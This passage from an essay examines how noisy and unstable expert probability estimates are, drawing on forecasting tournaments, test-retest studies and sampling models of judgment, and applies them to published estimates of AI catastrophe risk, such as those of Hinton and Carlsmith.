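An analyst could estimate the noise from the excess movement, but only for people who weigh evidence correctly. Augenblick and Rabin show that overreacting to news, or forgetting older evidence, also produces excess movement, while underreacting produces too little. A noisy expert who underreacts could therefore pass the test because the two effects cancel out. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Most AI news is weak evidence about whether there will be a catastrophe by 2100, so an expert who follows it closely might show excess movement without any occasion noise.

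### Results from real forecasts

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers could update their forecasts whenever they liked and made 593,218 estimates in total. Their estimates moved 20% more than their falling uncertainty justified. The excess movement was 0.0137 per change, and 64% of the volunteers had some.

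Random error could explain the whole 20% excess only if the errors had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points when the forecaster's real estimate was 50%. Augenblick and Rabin think that is implausibly large for errors in reporting a belief. They add that if the beliefs themselves varied at random, it might be right to conclude that the person was not updating rationally. The excess therefore shows that something other than learning moved these forecasts, but it doesn't show how much was occasion noise and how much was overreaction.

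Excess movement was also a fairly lasting trait. Among forecasters who made more than the average number of estimates, a person's excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with their excess movement in the second half. A single figure for the noise in "expert estimates" would hide these differences between people.

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, used data from the same tournament to test whether forecasters whose estimates moved around more were less accurate. They studied 515 people who had updated their forecasts on at least ten questions. The average person made two forecasts per question, and the average change was 20 percentage points. They grouped people by how often they updated and by how far they moved, and compared the groups' Brier scores, which measure error from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible).

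| Typical updates | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

Small updates and frequent updates seem to help for different reasons. People who made small updates were more accurate from their first forecast, so they had less to correct. People who updated frequently started out no better than others but improved as they followed the news. Superforecasters did both, with about five forecasts per question and an average change of 11 points. People who often re-entered their old number were slightly less accurate.

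Forecasters would not necessarily become more accurate by forcing themselves to make smaller changes. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the scores as if every update had been 30% smaller, accuracy got worse by up to 4%. Making updates 20–30% larger improved it by 0.3%. Yet the same forecasters showed excess movement on Augenblick and Rabin's test. One explanation is that they gave real news slightly too little weight while their estimates also varied at random. The excess was concentrated among people who made large updates, at 0.074 per question compared with 0.006 for those who made small ones.

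These results come from questions that stayed open for a median of 81 days, and forecasters saw their scores throughout the season. In 73% of cases, the question depended on a deadline and the status quo held. A forecaster could do well on such questions by steadily lowering her estimate as time ran out. On the remaining questions, forecasters who made small updates were still more accurate, but the link was weaker and not statistically significant. Lowering an estimate as the deadline nears is of almost no use for forecasting AI catastrophe by 2100. If someone puts the risk at 10%, spread evenly over the rest of the century, a year without a catastrophe should lower her estimate by only about an eighth of a percentage point. Small, frequent updates may still be a sign of accuracy in an AI expert, but nobody has shown that they are.

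### The limits of one person's path

A single person's record is rarely long enough for the test to be conclusive. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a rational person who starts at 10% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 1.64. The expert who alternates between 10% and 20% would have to change her answer 165 times to exceed that, which would take almost 14 years at one change a month. They describe such cut-offs as conservative, and the true limit is probably lower. Until her total movement reaches the limit, she can attribute it to unusually contradictory news.

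The test also can't show that one person's estimate moves too little. If the evidence arrives in tiny pieces, a rational person's estimate can approach certainty in steps so small that the test measures almost no movement.

Combining many people's records makes the test more powerful. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend using it only when total movement across all the records is at least 3. The first and last answers of the 11 concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration give a total movement of only 0.107. Their total fall in uncertainty is close to that, at 0.103, but one person's drop from 60% to 30% accounts for 0.09 of the movement.

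The geopolitical forecasters covered 291 events, so an unusual run of news about one could be offset by news about another. But experts forecasting AI catastrophe are all watching the same history, so a year of repeated surprises could produce excess movement in hundreds of them at once, even if they were all perfectly rational. The test also barely registers changes in very small probabilities. A sceptic who goes from 0.1% to 0.02% adds less than a millionth to total movement.

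### Expecting to be more worried later

People can also use the rule about expected future estimates to check their own views. In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith discusses people who become much more worried about AI each time a new model comes out. This makes sense if the model is better than they expected. But if they expected it to be about that good, and could have guessed that seeing it would frighten them, they should have been more worried beforehand.

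He gives the example of someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a future model, will be "scary smart". She puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. When GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, her estimate rises to 50%. Had she foreseen that reaction, her earlier estimate would have been 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. She didn't learn much from the release, since she already thought GPT-6 would probably be scary smart, but she had misjudged how she would think about such a model once it was real.

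Carlsmith believes he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he estimated a 5% risk by 2070 and a 65% probability that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then, which together implied a risk of only about 8% if such systems were built. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that when facing machines that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion. He more than doubled his estimate soon afterwards, but his 2022 note did not explain why. In the essay, he leans towards the explanation that he was "just wrong", though he allows that he may have received some worrying evidence between the two estimates.

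The question and the evidence were much the same, but he noticed that two of his own numbers did not fit with what he believed. This kind of change is neither learning about the world nor random noise. Augenblick and Rabin's test would nevertheless count it as excess movement, as it does any move towards 50%. A rational person at 5% can also double her estimate, as long as she thought the chance of doing so was at most 50%. More generally, the chance that an estimate will ever grow x-fold should be at most 1 in x. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had suggested a probability of 0.00002%. Someone who really holds that view should see at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever having good reason to go above 0.2%.

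Carlsmith thinks people break these limits because their gut feelings lag behind their arguments. He had expected language models to improve quickly, yet part of him was still surprised when he tried the latest ones. He compares this to young men who go to war knowing the trenches will be horrible but don't feel it until they get there. If he is right, an expert's estimate may jump when a model is released, even though she learns little from the release. The jump would look like learning to anyone comparing her answers before and after.

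Carlsmith himself raises most of the reasons to be careful with this argument. One is that a later feeling may be less trustworthy than an earlier judgment. Someone with a fear of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once she is on the plane, but she should not raise her estimate in advance. Carlsmith tends to trust his future self about AI, because his future self will have seen more, but he admits this is a judgment call. People who think new models provoke panic could reasonably refuse to adjust their estimates in advance.

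Some perfectly rational people should also expect to become more worried. In an example he credits to Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will tell them so. There is therefore an 80% chance that they will see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably survivable can expect to become a little more worried as the technology arrives, but a jump from 8% to 50% would need some other explanation.

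The most serious objection is that the rule assumes a person has a complete set of beliefs about what she might learn and how she would respond, which people who name a tiny probability usually don't have. Carlsmith imagines someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato, who offers 1 in 10⁵⁰ and a moment later 1 in 10⁴⁰. Her estimate has grown ten-billion-fold without any evidence, but it would be silly to accuse her of misjudging new evidence. He also warns that people might cling to a bad estimate because a large correction would make their earlier selves look irrational. He argues that it is better to say "oops" and move to the right number, even if the old number implied that the move was almost impossible.

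These objections weaken the argument as a test of whether someone is rational, but it still works well as a question for an expert to ask herself. If she expects next year's models to be much better and also expects them to alarm her, she needs a reason for not changing her estimate now.

### Public figures who changed their numbers

News reports often treat a well-known researcher's latest figure as a change of mind. Checking this requires comparing the researcher's dated statements to see whether they concern the same event over the same period.

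In November 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and member of OpenAI's board, put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). This is far more alarming than a 10% risk over a decade or a century, since a 10% risk every year would add up to about 65% over ten years. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with an older estimate for a longer period. It is also a single estimate, and Carlsmith mentions Christiano among the people whose level of concern is volatile.

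Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI risk, has given many more figures. Fortune (2023) reports one clear change of mind from that year, when Hinton said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI could surpass human abilities. His later statements differ mainly in what they refer to:

| Date | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI has catastrophic consequences for humanity | About 10% |
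| 2024 | AI is an existential threat | Over 50% as his own view, 10–20% allowing for other people's |
| 2025 | AI takes over | 10–20% |
| September 2026 | AI kills everyone, discussed as a risk within ten years | 10% is not unreasonable |
| October 2026 | AI causes human extinction in the coming decades | 10–20% |

Hinton's estimate has hardly changed since 2024, although the evidence and the question have both changed a good deal. The question has varied between takeover and extinction, which takeover need not cause, and between ten years and several decades. *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that he used to think such a disaster might be 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less. He may believe that the same total risk will arrive sooner, which would explain the steady percentage, but he also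 told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. He had called the 2025 figure a "wild guess", according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*.

In a 2024 video, Hinton said that he actually thought the risk was above 50%, but that he didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. His figure of 10–20% took into account "the opinions of everybody I know". The gap between 50% and the middle of that range is 1.7 in log-odds, larger than any change in his public figures over the following two years. Much of their stability may therefore come from blending in other people's views, which would keep the estimate steady even if his own view changed.

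In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's figure was based on neither science nor research. Hinton replied in a *Guardian* interview that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). He said nobody would get into a car if told that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. If the figure is only meant to convey that the danger is real, Hinton would have little reason to raise it from 10–20% to 15–25% after a year of worrying news, even if his own credence had risen.

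## Variation in repeated judgments when nothing has changed

Augenblick and Rabin's test can detect excess movement in a forecaster's estimates, but it can't distinguish noise from overreaction to news. An experimenter can separate the two by repeating a question when there has been no news, because any difference between the answers is then occasion noise. None of the projects that questioned people twice about AI did this cleanly, so the best evidence comes from students, householders and professionals judging other things.

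### Students and householders

Whitcomb, Önkal, Benson and Curley wrote in 1993 that nobody had comprehensively studied the reliability of probability judgments, although decision analysts depended on them. For *An evaluation of the reliability of probability judgments across response modes*, they had people express probabilities as numbers, pie diagrams and odds, and compared the judgments over time. The judgments were reliable in all three formats on every measure the researchers tried.

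People can be reliable in this sense even when their individual answers vary a great deal. *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments* (Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) analysed four experiments with 323 participants. Those in the newer experiments were mostly students at the University of Warwick. Each participant answered every question three times. Three of the experiments asked about the weather on a random day in England, for example the probability that it would be warm, or snowy, or both. The fourth asked about one-off future events, such as an early general election in the UK. The first experiment had 40 questions, so each person made 120 judgments, without receiving any new information about English weather.

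People's answers varied most when they averaged about 50%, and least when they averaged close to 0% or 100%. Sundh and colleagues describe this with a simple formula, in which m is a person's average answer to a question:

**variance of the answers = β × m(1 − m) + α**

For the future events, they estimated β at 0.156 and α at −0.006. The table converts these figures into standard deviations. The last column gives the approximate equivalent in log-odds, found by dividing the standard deviation by m(1 − m).

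| Average answer | Standard deviation | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 percentage points | 0.7 |
| 20% | 14 percentage points | 0.9 |
| 10% | 9 percentage points | 1.0 |
| 5% | 4 percentage points | 0.8 |

Someone whose answers average 10% therefore looks twice as steady in percentage points as someone whose answers average 50%, but slightly less steady in log-odds. The weather experiments give similar results, with values between 0.7 and 1.0 at both 10% and 50%. Sundh and colleagues favor the explanation that people base each answer on a few remembered or imagined cases. They add that models with constant noise on a log-odds scale can also produce the pattern if the noise's standard deviation is above about 0.8. Typing errors alone could not produce it, because they would add about as much variation at 5% as at 50%.

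The formula doesn't help with very small probabilities because it implies that the variance falls to zero when the average answer is about 4%, which is higher than many experts' estimates of AI catastrophe. The symmetrical pattern also may not hold for every kind of question. In five experiments on the probabilities of dice rolls, Tee and Sundh found that answers below 50% varied the most.

People also soon learn the answers to questions about the weather or the next election, unlike questions about the year 2100. The probability of living to a given age is a better comparison in this respect. De Bresser (2019), in *Measuring Subjective Survival Expectations*, compared answers that members of a Dutch household panel gave in two surveys, usually in the same month and a median of one week apart. One survey asked for a percentage and the other for a number from 0 to 10, but the questions were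 otherwise alike.

The two answers were identical in only about 20% of the 4,062 pairs, and the correlations for different target ages ranged from 0.53 to 0.68. Among men asked about reaching 75, the correlation was 0.66 and the standard deviation was 23 percentage points in one survey and 19 in the other. The standard error of a single answer was therefore roughly 11 to 13 points. A week is too short for most people to learn much about how long they will live.

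Some of the difference comes from rounding. If a respondent says 50% whenever her view is between 25% and 75%, she can give two different numbers without changing her mind. De Bresser found that 61–77% of the pairs were consistent if he assumed the greatest possible rounding, but this standard is generous enough that 100% in one survey and 55% in the other could express the same view. The change of scale also mattered for the oldest target ages, where the average answer was about 10 percentage points higher on the 0–10 scale.

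People's general optimism about their survival was steadier than any single estimate they gave. When de Bresser fitted a model to all of each person's answers, the lasting personal component correlated at about 0.8–0.9 between the two surveys. An AI expert might likewise be consistently worried but give a different probability each time someone asks.

### Professionals who judged the same case twice

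Professionals might be steadier than students or householders, since they make similar judgments every working day. Ashton (2000) reviewed studies of professionals who judged identical cases twice in experiments resembling their normal work. The studies came mainly from medicine, psychology, meteorology, human resources and business. He separated judgments repeated within a single session from those repeated a few days to several months later.

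Repeating a judgment within a session leaves no time for learning, but it may miss some of the noise, because the judge is probably in the same mood and reading the question the same way both times. Ashton found that average reliability differed between the two designs and between professions. He also found the studies so uneven in method and quality that he called knowledge of this basic property of judgment "quite meager".

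One experiment shows what the differences can look like in practice. Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007), in *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, paid seven experienced software consultants to estimate how many hours they would need for a series of programming tasks. The consultants attended three half-day sessions about a month apart and made 20 estimates in each. Six tasks appeared twice, always in different sessions. The consultants only estimated the work and did not carry it out, so they never learned whether their first answers had been right. These are their estimates for one of the six tasks:

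| Consultant | First estimate (hours) | Second estimate (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 6 | 16 |
| 4 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 80 | 30 |
| 6 | 40 | 40 |
| 7 | 7 | 8 |

Across all six tasks, the higher estimate in each pair exceeded the lower by 71% on average, with a median of 50%. The two estimates were identical in seven of the 42 pairs, and in 15 pairs one was at least double the other. Every consultant had at least one pair that differed this much. The second estimate was higher in 18 pairs and lower in 17, as one would expect from random variation. If the consultants had learned something general about the software, such as that it was harder to modify than it looked, most of the changes should have gone the same way.

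Grimstad and Jørgensen studied only seven consultants and did not choose them at random. Three had been among the most accurate estimators in an earlier experiment and three among the least accurate. The researchers found no clear link between accuracy and consistency, but a single unusual consultant was enough to change the direction of the correlation.

Other professionals have been both more and less consistent. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* describes 34 repeat assessments in which medical experts rated a patient's chances of recovery on a scale of levels. The median change was zero levels, and most of the other changes were small. The breadth of the levels helped keep the ratings stable. One ran from just over 25% to 50%, so an expert could nearly double the probability without changing the rating.

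*Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* reported much worse results. Researchers sent four experts a questionnaire four and a half months after they had first answered it, and three replied. One skipped questions, and the other two gave some answers that contradicted their other answers. For the questions that could be analysed, reliability was 0.22, with an interval from −0.27 to 1.00. Three people are too few to show whether experts in general are this unreliable. The first round also took place at an organised event and the second by post, so the experts may have misunderstood questions that someone could have explained in person.

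### High correlations and large changes

The correlation between the software consultants' first and second estimates was 0.7, which many researchers would consider respectable, even though the typical pair differed by half. A correlation depends on how large the changes are compared with the differences between the things being judged, and these tasks ranged from an hour or two to several days. A consultant who estimates two hours and then four for a small task, and 40 hours and then 20 for a large one, has still judged the large task to be longer both times.

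The correlation between the consultants' first and second estimates is about 0.8 across all 42 pairs, but only about 0.6 among people judging the same task. Both figures are calculated from the published estimates on a logarithmic scale, which treats every doubling alike. The changes between estimates are the same in both cases, but the first correlation is higher because it also reflects the consultants' ability to tell a large job from a small one.

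The same problem would affect a survey that asked AI experts about several risks. Suppose each expert estimates, on two occasions, the probability of a cyberattack that kills 50 people and the probability of human extinction. Almost all of them will rate the attack as more likely both times, so the correlation between their first and second answers, pooled across both risks, will be high. That correlation would be little help in predicting whether an expert who says 5% for extinction today will say 2% or 12% next week. The standard error of measurement is more useful than the correlation for deciding how seriously to take a single expert's 10%.

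### Occasion noise beside differences between people

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* is about judgments that ought to be identical but aren't. Their examples include doctors and judges who make different decisions in the morning and the afternoon, or on Monday and Wednesday. *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, an interview-based article in The Conversation, describes another case from the book, in which a fingerprint analyst who has only the print to go on calls it a match one day and inconclusive another. Kahneman said in the interview that "we cannot identify noise in a particular judgement", because it shows up only when there are several judgments to compare.

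Kahneman and his co-authors divide the noise in a group's judgments into three parts. Level noise arises because some judges are more severe than others in every case. Stable pattern noise comes from judges' lasting departures from their own general tendency, as when a judge who is lenient overall is hard on drivers who speed. Occasion noise is the variation that remains. On a panel of forecasters, an expert who gives high probabilities for every kind of disaster contributes level noise, while one who worries about AI much more than her views on pandemics and nuclear war would suggest contributes stable pattern noise. Neither of these kinds of noise is necessarily an error.

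A survey that asks each expert once can't separate occasion noise from stable pattern noise. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) examined how assessors rated published papers, and at first much of the variation looked random. As more detailed descriptions of the papers were added to the models, a growing share of that variation turned out to come from what each assessor valued. Some of the apparently random variation in AI forecasts could also reflect lasting views that a survey doesn't ask about.

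Kahneman and colleagues conclude that occasion noise is real but usually smaller than the lasting differences between people. The software estimates fit this pattern, but the gap is small. In natural logarithms of hours, the error in a single estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.42, compared with about 0.51 for the lasting differences between consultants judging the same task. Occasion noise therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the variance in a set of estimates for one task.

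By coincidence, the figure for a single answer in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk is also 0.42. In both cases, this amounts to multiplying or dividing a typical estimate by about 1.5, because log-odds and ordinary logarithms are almost the same for small probabilities. But the AI figure includes learning as well as noise. The lasting differences between the AI participants, who were recruited from opposite camps, were also about five times as large as those between the consultants.

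### Remembering the first answer

An expert who remembers her first answer can repeat it without rethinking the question, and the experimenter will record perfect stability. Suppose the occasion noise in an expert's fresh answers has a standard deviation of 0.60 in log-odds, but on half of all retests she repeats her old number from memory. Half of the recorded changes will be zero, which halves their variance, so an analyst would estimate the noise at 0.42 instead of 0.60. Even a vague memory can make her answers look more stable, because if she recalls saying "about 10%", she may start from there and adjust.

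Grimstad and Jørgensen tried to keep the consultants from recalling their earlier estimates by leaving at least a month between repeats and mixing the 12 repeated tasks with 48 that appeared only once. They assumed that the consultants would not recognise the repeated tasks. In the first experiment analysed by Sundh and colleagues, participants would have had to remember dozens of similar answers to repeat them. De Bresser's respondents often had only a week between surveys, but the change of scale made it harder for them to repeat an answer exactly.

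None of these methods would work well on someone who is regularly asked about AI catastrophe. A programmer has little reason to remember that she once estimated 16 hours for a database change, but an AI researcher may have given her probability of catastrophe in interviews, defended it online and heard colleagues repeat it. She will probably still remember the number a year later, even if the experimenter mixes the question in with many others. To keep memory from affecting the result, the experimenter may have to ask a question she has never answered in that form, such as one about a different year or a different number of deaths, and then allow for the change of question.

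### From these experiments to AI catastrophe

The experiments tested different people on different questions, so we can only infer what their results imply for estimates of AI catastrophe. There is reason to expect AI experts to be steadier than the software consultants, who had about 12 minutes for each task and had probably never thought about it before. Some AI experts have spent years on the arguments about catastrophe, so the considerations that occur to them should vary less from one day to the next. An expert who has published a number also has an incentive to stick to it, since any change invites questions. This would make her answers steadier, but her credence could still vary as much as before.

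The lack of feedback, however, suggests that experts' estimates of AI catastrophe may be less steady. Grimstad and Jørgensen cite research that found weather forecasters far more consistent than stockbrokers. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, attribute weather forecasters' accuracy to plentiful data, detailed feedback and constant practice in putting numbers on uncertainty. AI experts have none of these for catastrophe. Wright and colleagues are mainly concerned with accuracy, but it seems reasonable to infer that experts without feedback will also be less consistent. Feedback would teach an expert which considerations deserve weight, and without it she may weigh them differently each time.

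Very small probabilities may be even harder to report consistently. If the noise is still about 0.8 in log-odds at that end of the scale, an expert whose settled view is 0.1% will answer between about 0.05% and 0.2% two times out of three. The range could easily be wider, because most people have some feeling for the difference between 10% and 20% but very little for the difference between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand. The sceptic who deleted a zero from a tiny estimate may not be unusual.

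The results from the software consultants and the students suggest a rough range for an expert whose settled view is 10%. With noise of 0.42, she would answer between 7% and 15% two times out of three, and with noise of 0.8, between 5% and 20%. Even if she learned nothing between March and June, her two answers would differ by at least as much as the imagined expert's 10% and 20% about one time in six at the lower noise level and nearly half the time at the higher one.

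## Why one person produces different numbers

An expert whose answer moves between 7% and 15% without any news may have a settled credence that she reports imprecisely. On this read-out view, averaging enough of her answers would recover the credence. On the construction view, she has no stored number and builds a new answer each time from whatever comes to mind. There is then no exact number to recover, only a tendency to answer within a certain range.

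The two views predict different patterns in repeated answers. In *Noise in Cognition*, Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain that the read-out view is usually modelled as a fixed response plus a random error. In this model, the error follows a bell curve, has the same spread for every question and is unrelated to the error in the previous answer. If people instead construct their answers, the variation should depend on how many considerations they think of and how much these conflict. Answers given close together should also resemble each other, because one thought leads to the next.

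Sundh and colleagues found that variation peaks near 50%, which rules out the simplest read-out model, a bell-curve error of constant size. That model can't produce the peak even when answers are limited to between 0% and 100%, although a constant error in log-odds still could if it were large enough.

Choices between gambles are better evidence that people construct their judgments when asked. In research that Sanborn and colleagues review, people reversed about a quarter of their choices between two gambles of similar value when they faced the same pair again. They were inconsistent only 2–5% of the time when one gamble was plainly better, such as a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10 against a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. Slips in reporting a finished judgment would affect both kinds of choice, so much of the variation seems to arise while people weigh the options.

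Successive errors are also related, at least in simple tasks. When people tried to press a key every three seconds, up to 1,000 times, their errors drifted slowly and large changes tended to follow large changes. Forecasting is very different from pressing a key, but if errors in probability estimates behave the same way, an expert who answers twice in one afternoon will look steadier than one who answers in two different months, even if she has forgotten her first answer.

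### Counting memories and miscounting them

Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose a model in which people follow the rules of probability but make random mistakes in recalling the past. Suppose someone wants to estimate the chance of snow on a random day. She goes through the days she remembers, counts the snowy ones and divides by the total. Each time she checks a day, there is a small probability d that she mistakes a snowy day for a snowless one or the reverse.

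Let p be the share of her remembered days that really were snowy. She correctly counts a fraction 1 − d of those, and wrongly counts a fraction d of the others, so on average

**estimate = (1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d**

If she remembers 1,000 days, 10 of them snowy, and d is 5%, she will on average count 9.5 of the 10 snowy days and wrongly count 49.5 of the other 990 as snowy. The total is 59, so her estimate will average 5.9% instead of 1%. If 500 of the days were snowy, she would on average miss 25 and wrongly add 25, so her estimate would average the correct 50%.

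| Share of remembered days (p) | Average estimate if d = 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 86% |

She has the same chance, d, of misreading a day with the event as a day without it, but when the event is rare, there are many more days she can wrongly count than days she can miss. Random error therefore systematically raises her estimates of small probabilities, and her average answer can never fall below d. Averaging repeated answers doesn't remove this upward bias, because they all share it. Test-retest reliability doesn't reveal it either, since anything that stays the same is treated as part of the true score.

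The original model explains the bias better than the variation. The variance of the estimates is d(1 − d)/m, where m is the number of remembered days, so if m is 1,000 and d is 5%, the standard deviation is only 0.7 percentage points. The variance is also the same for rare and common events, whereas real answers vary most near 50%. Both problems shrink if the person checks only a small sample of their memories each time.

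### Testing the model on combined estimates

Nobody can observe p or d directly, so Costello and Watts looked for combinations of estimates in which the bias should cancel out. For any two events A and B, probability theory requires that

**P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0**

In the model, every estimate includes the same added d. Two of the estimates are added and two subtracted, so the d terms cancel and the sum should still average zero even though each estimate is biased.

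They checked this with 83 people's judgments of 12 pairs of weather events in Ireland, such as "cloudy" and "cold". The sum averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale, but single values varied widely (standard deviation 27). In 49% of cases, the same people broke a basic rule of probability by rating two kinds of weather together as more likely than one of them alone.

A second experiment, with 66 students, included combinations that should leave one d over and others that should leave two. As predicted, those that should leave two were about twice as large as those that should leave one. The values of d calculated for each person from different combinations also agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.79.

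Some of this support is weaker than it looks. In the second experiment, the combinations that should have averaged zero came to −0.01, but only because one type averaged −3.90 and the other 3.82. Costello and Watts later proposed that people make more errors when they judge two events together, which can explain these gaps. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) raise the more basic problem that someone who answered 50% to every question would produce a similar pattern, with zeros in the same places and nonzero values in the same two-to-one ratio. The tests show that something pulls people's estimates towards the middle, but the cause need not be misread memories.

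### A few mental samples and a prior

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the same pull as a sensible correction. They imagine someone who can recall only one throw at a fairground coconut, which was a hit. Her success rate is 100%, but she would be foolish to conclude that the next throw is certain to hit. She should combine the small sample with a prior, which is what she expected the probability to be before considering any examples.

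In their model, a person recalls or imagines N cases, and the event happens in S of them. She then reports

**estimate = (S + b)/(N + 2b)**

where b sets the strength of the prior. The effect is the same as adding b imaginary successes and b imaginary failures to the sample. With b = 1, a single successful throw leads to an estimate of two-thirds.

The average estimate is the same as in Costello and Watts's model, with d equal to b/(N + 2b). For example, if b is 1 and N is 18, d is 5%. An event that happens in 1% of the cases she could draw will again get an average estimate of 5.9%, although this time she has not misread anything.

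The number of samples also determines how much her answers vary. The variance is Np(1 − p)/(N + 2b)², which gives these results for an event with a p of 10% when b is 1:

| Samples drawn | Average answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 points |
| 6 | 20% | 9.2 points |
| 18 | 14% | 6.4 points |
| 98 | 10.8% | 3.0 points |

An unchanging estimate can come from a great deal of thought or from none. The answers of someone who draws 98 samples are steadier and closer to 10% than those of someone who draws six. But someone who draws none gives the steadiest answers, because she always defaults to 50%.

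Real answers vary as much as if people drew very few samples. The formula that Sundh and colleagues fitted to judgments of future events has the same form as the sampler's variance, and their figures correspond to about six samples and a d of 4%. Their formula gives no variation at an average answer of about 4% because that is the lowest average the model allows.

### Telling the two models apart

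The models differ on conditional questions, such as how likely ice is if the day is frosty. In the noise model, a person divides the number of days she reads as both icy and frosty by the number she reads as frosty. If an analyst combines her conditional answers to calculate the overall chance of ice, the result should match her direct estimate on average. In the sampler, she pulls each conditional answer towards 50% separately, so the calculated chance and her direct estimate differ on average.

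Zhu and colleagues predicted that the gap would be positive for two rare, closely linked kinds of weather and negative for two common ones. They tested this by asking 59 people about "icy" and "frosty" days and about "normal" and "typical" days. Seven of the eight combinations differed from zero in the predicted direction, and the sampler best fitted the average answers of 40 of the 59 people. In a second experiment with 84 people and more loosely linked weather, the combinations no longer distinguished between the models, but the sampler still fitted 52 of the 84 people better.

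These results mainly concern how people handle conditional questions. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the noise model would make the same average predictions as the sampler if it were set up to handle such questions in the same way.

The full range of a person's answers could distinguish the models more directly. Suppose an event has a p of 1% and someone considers 18 cases. In the sampler, with b = 1, she will find no examples 83% of the time and answer 5%, the lowest answer she can give. If she instead misreads 5% of the cases and uses no prior, she will answer 0% about a third of the time. When Zhu and colleagues compared the models with people's individual answers, the sampler did better if they assumed small samples. With larger samples, its advantage disappeared in the first experiment, and it did worse in the second.

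Both models raise the estimate of an unlikely event by as much as they lower the estimate of its opposite, so the two should still add up to 100% on average. Neither model can therefore explain the results in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments* (Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 1,162 people in the United States how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win particular states in the 2020 election. In 72.1% of cases, a person's probabilities for an outcome and its opposite added up to more than 100%.

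Huang and colleagues propose a different model that includes a general tendency to give high numbers. It fitted 66% of their participants better than the Bayesian sampler did, but did no better on Zhu and colleagues' weather data. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, caution that researchers have not yet established how widespread this overestimation is. An expert could have both biases. Asking her for the probability of avoiding AI catastrophe as well as the probability of catastrophe would help to tell them apart, because a pull towards the middle leaves the total at 100% on average, while a general tendency to answer high raises it above 100%.

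### From snowy days to imagined futures

Nobody remembers an AI catastrophe, so an expert who searched her memory for examples would find none. According to Costello and Watts's model, her estimates would then average d, the rate at which she misreads her memories, however worried she was. Experts' averages would differ only because some misread their memories more often than others. That is hard to believe of the sceptics and concerned participants whose estimates were still 0.12% and 20% after eight weeks of arguing about AI. Huang and colleagues similarly object that the model would assign a probability of d to "a flying cat made of cheese".

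To apply either model to AI catastrophe, we must assume that experts sample something other than memories. Zhu and colleagues already allow for imagined cases. An expert might picture several ways the next few decades could go and notice how many end in catastrophe. Suppose she pictures six futures and b is 0.27, the value Zhu and colleagues obtained from how often people use words such as "doubtful" and "likely". She will answer 4% if none of the six ends in catastrophe and 19% if one does. She could give the first answer in March and the second in June without having learned anything.

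If this account is right, experts who think for longer should give steadier answers. Those among them who consider catastrophe unlikely should also give lower estimates, because the prior has less influence when the sample is larger. Anything that makes catastrophe easier to imagine, such as a bad mood or a paper the expert has just read, should raise the estimate. The examples in the question may matter too. *The samplr package* describes findings that people give lower probabilities when a question mentions unlikely examples of an event than when it mentions likely ones.

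The order of her thoughts should also matter. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) describes a model in which each imagined possibility depends on the one before, so a person who starts with a disaster will tend to think of similar disasters next. She would then learn less from her six futures than from six independent ones, and her answer would depend heavily on which future she imagined first.

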